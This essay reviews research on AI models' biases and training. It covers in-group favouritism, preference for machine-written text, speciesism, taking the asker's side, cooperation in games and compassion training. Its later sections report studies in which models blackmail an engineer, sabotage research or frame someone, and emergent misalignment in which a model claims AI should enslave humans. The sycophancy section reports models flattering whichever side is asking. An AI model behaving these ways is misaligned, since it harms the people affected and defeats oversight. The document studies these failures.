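In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's experiment with schoolboys for 64 AI agents, which are language models set up to act in a simulation. The agents belonged to two arbitrary groups and chose from tables with 13 columns, each giving points to an insider and an outsider. Three versions of the table varied how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

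When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents chose columns that favoured their own group, compared with trials in which both recipients came from the same group. This happened with every table. When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared and choices moved back towards the middle of the table.

The previous section raised the worry that AI systems might treat one another as insiders and people as outsiders. In this experiment they did the opposite, discriminating against other agents but not against people. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed a general habit of favouritism from human writing, along with a separate norm of treating humans fairly that restrains it. They also report that the norm can fail when an agent doubts that the other party is human. This matters in practice because an assistant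 often can't tell whether a stranger online is human.

A more mundane explanation is that a model may recognise Tajfel's experiment, which appears in many textbooks, and reproduce the result from its training data. It may then stop doing so when adding humans makes the situation unfamiliar. Either way, the agents lost nothing by their choices, so the experiment doesn't show that they would give anything up for their group.

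### A shared taste for machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on whether language models favour one another. It used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, as if advising someone on what to buy, read or watch.

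Five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Across all the product comparisons that included human judges, the models chose the machine-written text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than the humans did.

If this were something like kinship, a model should favour its own text most of all. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested that by reanalysing the data. Żatuchin, who also has an affiliation with a company called Rankfor.AI, divided each result into four parts:

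share choosing the machine's text = average + writer's appeal + chooser's leaning + own-model premium

The writer's appeal is how much all the models favour one model's descriptions, and the chooser's leaning is how much one model favours machine-written text in general. The premium applies only when a model judges its own text. Because each of the five models both wrote and chose, the premium equals the average preference for a model's own text minus the average preference for other models' text. For products, that is 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points.

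Chance could easily produce such a difference, since 29 of the 120 ways of matching the five choosers to the five writers give a premium at least as large as the true matching does. For films the premium was 5.4 points, and for paper abstracts it was slightly negative. Over all three sets it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have shown a premium of five points but can't rule out one of two or three.

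Żatuchin discusses one other experiment of this kind, in which four models did favour their own text, by about 15 points. The models were answering factual questions using two passages, and a passage a model had written repeated the answer the model would have given anyway. The preference may therefore reflect agreement with the content rather than favouritism towards their own kind.

The five models, all now old, therefore seem to prefer the same kind of prose, and probably didn't choose machine-written descriptions to benefit the machines that wrote them. Their choices could still harm people. A potter who writes her own product descriptions may lose customers to a competitor who uses a model to write them, much as outsiders in the human experiments lost money to people who felt no hostility toward them.

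### Animals

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 short statements by imaginary users that expressed speciesism, or discrimination against a being because of its species. One statement, for example, praised a new jacket made of pigskin. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

The models' judgements followed Western custom closely. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. Rabbits received the most protection and sheep the least. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

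The gap between 86% and 34% is weaker evidence of narrow concern than it looks. The benchmark gives full marks only to a model that condemns every statement, including the one about the jacket. Someone may care a good deal about pigs without thinking it wrong to buy pigskin. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that gives pigs no weight from one that gives them some weight but gives more to the buyer's freedom.

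Jotautaitė and colleagues therefore also gave seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people. The models agreed slightly less than people do with statements such as the claim that humans may use animals however they like. But in the sinking-boat dilemmas from the study of children, they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. The models' stated opinions were thus a poor guide to their choices, as people's often are.

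Mental capacity seemed to explain some of these choices. The models showed no preference for a person over an animal described as equally capable, and they tended to save the animal when it was the more capable one. American adults who read about the magical snowfall also preferred clever individuals, but they gave extra weight to being human. Jotautaitė and colleagues call their interpretation tentative, partly because the models had probably seen the questionnaires in training.

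In a third test, the models often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to write them for other animals. This distinction is hard to defend on principle, since a pig can suffer at least as much as many animals that nobody farms. The models seem to have learned the distinction from people, along with the reasons people give for it.

### Siding with the person who asks

When a woman asks an assistant about a quarrel with her sister, the assistant gets only her account. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested whether models side with the person asking. They gave 11 models each side's account of the same moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong.

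Both answers concern the same quarrel, so a considered view about who was to blame can't explain them. Part of the effect may be reasonable, since an adviser who hears only one side has to rely on it. But a careful adviser would add that the sister might tell the story differently.

This bias favours the user, but it is not clearly a form of concern for her. A user whose assistant always agrees with her may fall out with a sister she would rather have stayed close to. The bias looks more like Byrnes's Approval Reward than his Sympathy Reward, because it earns the user's approval whether or not it helps her.

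Training could easily make a model favour its user. When developers tune a model on users' ratings, the user can reward an answer she likes, but her sister can't mark it down. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, argue that training for helpfulness pushes a model to agree with users, which discourages it from raising moral questions they didn't ask about. On this account, animals, like the sister, do badly because training rewards the model for pleasing the user.

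### Partners who stay and partners who change

In a 2022 experiment, players of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small models that anyone can download on the same game.

| | Same partner | Changing partners |
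|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

A fourth model, Falcon, also stayed above 87% in both versions, and the fifth, Llama, cooperated somewhat more when partners changed. None of the five showed a drop comparable to the human one, which is evidence against the idea that a model trained on human text will inherit every human limit on cooperation.

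This is weak evidence, however. Gao and Raffo told the models to act as humans and to choose only so as to maximise their own points, so cooperation didn't necessarily show kindness. The game also had no groups. Cooperating always meant answering with the letter B, which came first in the instructions. Qwen answered B every time, but it may have been favouring the letter or the first option. Models can have strong habits of this sort. In one of the comparisons that Żatuchin reanalysed, a version of Llama chose whichever text came first 92% of the time.

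Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, avoided the problem by varying the labels at random. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers and found no general tendency to cooperate. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who play a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

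A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but cooperation also varied within a company. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over several generations, while that of Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

The last round of a game with a known length is the most informative, because cooperating can no longer bring a later benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds but never in the last, so its earlier cooperation was apparently a way to earn points. The Claude model may have given some weight to its partner's score, followed a norm of fairness, or failed to work out that defecting in the last round was safe. Affonso can't rule out the third explanation.

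These are not the newest models, and the next generation could differ again. Still, all 25 models had learned from human writing, and they should have been much more alike if that alone determined how they treat others.

### Teaching a model compassion for animals

Developers may train a language model further on documents chosen for a purpose (midtraining) before they tune it on example answers or by reward (post-training). Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*) tried to add compassion during midtraining and measured how much remained after post-training.

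Both work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that wants AI systems to care about animals, so they had a stake in the outcome. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write a few thousand documents in the style of reports by research institutes and government bodies. The documents treated animal welfare as something competent institutions naturally consider, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Many said that AI assistants trained to be helpful, harmless and honest develop empathy for non-human beings. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on questions about animals with compassionate answers.

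The test had 26 questions about situations involving animals, including imaginary species. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they acknowledged that an animal could feel pain. Both copies then received further training on ordinary questions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples after the animal training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
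|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The first comparison is not quite fair, because the documents contained about 27 times as much text for the model to learn from. It is also unclear how much compassion remained at the end. Unrelated training raised the second copy's score by ten points between the last two rows, so the score must partly reflect skill at answering questions. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, while one trained on documents about urban density, with no mention of animals, scored 44.8%.

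That comparison also produced the result most relevant to narrow concern. Although the animal documents never mentioned humans, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on urban density on a short test that included questions about compassion for people (p = 0.007). It kept this lead after ordinary tuning (p = 0.009).

Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that the training strengthened compassion in general instead of tying it to particular animals, which would be the opposite of the human default. But the training documents repeated phrases such as "sentient beings" across dozens of subjects, so a model only had to know that people are sentient to apply the lesson to them. A boy who has fun with his brother isn't given a general label like this for what he learns.

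Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants raised the animal score more than documents that only praised animal welfare. It seems to help if the model learns that compassion is part of the character it will later play.

One weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote some of the documents and marked the tests, so it may have given higher marks to answers that sounded like its own writing. Its documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% and 38.4% for documents that two other companies' models wrote from the same templates. Nobody had checked its marks against those of human experts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also made many statistical comparisons without adjusting for their number, which makes chance findings more likely.

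### What later training wears away

Seawell and colleagues tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took two copies of the same kind of animal-trained model and tuned one on general helpfulness and the other on computer programming, using 5,000 examples each. They again used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge the answers, both to English questions from a newer version of the animal test and to a broader test of moral reasoning.

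| Later training | Animal test | Moral reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 71.9% |

Training on the helpfulness examples cut the score on the animal test by about 25 points, while training on the programming examples made no significant difference. The programming copy also scored higher than the helpfulness copy on animal questions in other languages, although all the later training was in English. The gap on the broader test disappeared once Malay and Hindi questions were included, partly because the programming copy more often replied in Hindi, which it wrote badly.

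Reinforcement learning lowered scores more, and with fewer examples. On the animal test in all languages, the starting model's average of roughly 44% fell to 15.4% after reinforcement learning on helpfulness and to 30.3% after reinforcement learning on programming. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had found that reinforcement learning left compassion intact, so the method alone can't determine the effect, which probably depends on the details of the rewards and examples.

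Seawell and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between helpfulness and compassion. Both concern how to respond to people's requests, so training on one disturbs the parts of the model used for the other, whereas programming uses different parts. If they are right, concern for outsiders is most at risk from the helpfulness training that turns a model into a product.

The style of the examples is another possible explanation. The helpfulness set was written by employees of the software company Databricks, who often gave short answers, while the programming set contains long ones. The judge gives credit for mentioning points such as evidence of pain or a less harmful alternative. A model trained on short answers will mention fewer of these points, which does not necessarily indicate less moral concern.

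Results on the animal test's few control questions support this second explanation. A model does well on these by not attributing feelings to things that have none, so one that had only stopped caring about animals should have done well. But the helpfulness copy lost 33 points on them too, so part of what it lost in training was apparently the ability to write a thoughtful answer.

### Training by example and training by reason

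Anthropic has studied how training generalizes in much larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which the model was an agent that could advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time on average.

Researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation, but this reduced how often the model gave in only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The right action was the same in both sets, so the explanations must have taught the model something that the actions alone did not.

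Even this training closely resembled the test. A model trained this way did no better on separate audits for other kinds of misbehaviour, so a developer relying on the original test would have thought the model safer than it was.

The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Although the AI faced no temptation of its own in these conversations, training on them worked about as well as training on the best of the earlier sets, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the audit results. The quality of the answers mattered. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude revised each answer in light of the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

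In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Unlike the compassion in the small Llama model, this improvement survived later training by reward. This may be because Anthropic used far more text and larger models. Another possible reason is that its later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which would reinforce what the documents taught, while the unrelated examples in the animal study did not reinforce compassion. This fits the evidence that people's learned generosity tends to fade when it goes unrewarded.

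Some of what Claude learned depended on its name. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in unfamiliar situations falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about treacherous machines.

All of this concerns how good conduct spreads from one kind of situation to another. The scenarios had human victims, and nobody varied whether the victim was a user, a stranger or an animal. A model could learn never to blackmail anyone and still give very little weight to the interests of most beings.

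The evidence is mixed even on whether training carries over from one situation to another. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing on behalf of another Anthropic team, which investigates what goes wrong inside the company's models.

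In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattering users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The two reports are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers can already define and measure, then looked for the same failures elsewhere. A character is harder to test because it should affect behaviour in situations nobody has thought of. Concern for outsiders is more like a character. A developer can write a test for flattery, but no list of tests will cover every being a model's actions might affect.

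### When a narrow lesson spreads widely

The effects of training can also spread much further than anyone intends. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 code-only examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered ordinary questions with dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

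In the control condition, other copies of the model learned from the same faulty code, but the user in these examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. Those copies did not turn malicious. The copies that did had apparently learned the simplest explanation of their examples, that the assistant is the sort of character who harms the people it deals with. The user's request gave the control examples an innocent explanation, so there was no such character to learn from them.

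The animal documents may have worked in the same way, by describing an assistant who considers everyone's welfare. If so, how broadly a model learns depends less on how many kinds of being appear in its training than on what the examples imply about the assistant's character. For example, a model trained on a hundred scenarios in which an assistant helps foreigners could learn to be kind in general, or only to be polite about nationality.

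Such a change may be harder to undo than to cause. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite later work in which further tuning corrected misaligned models in conversations but not in settings unlike a chat. Similarly, a developer who widens a model's concern with example conversations, and tests the result in more conversations, could fail to notice that the wider concern doesn't carry over to other settings, such as running a farm, until the model is already in use there.
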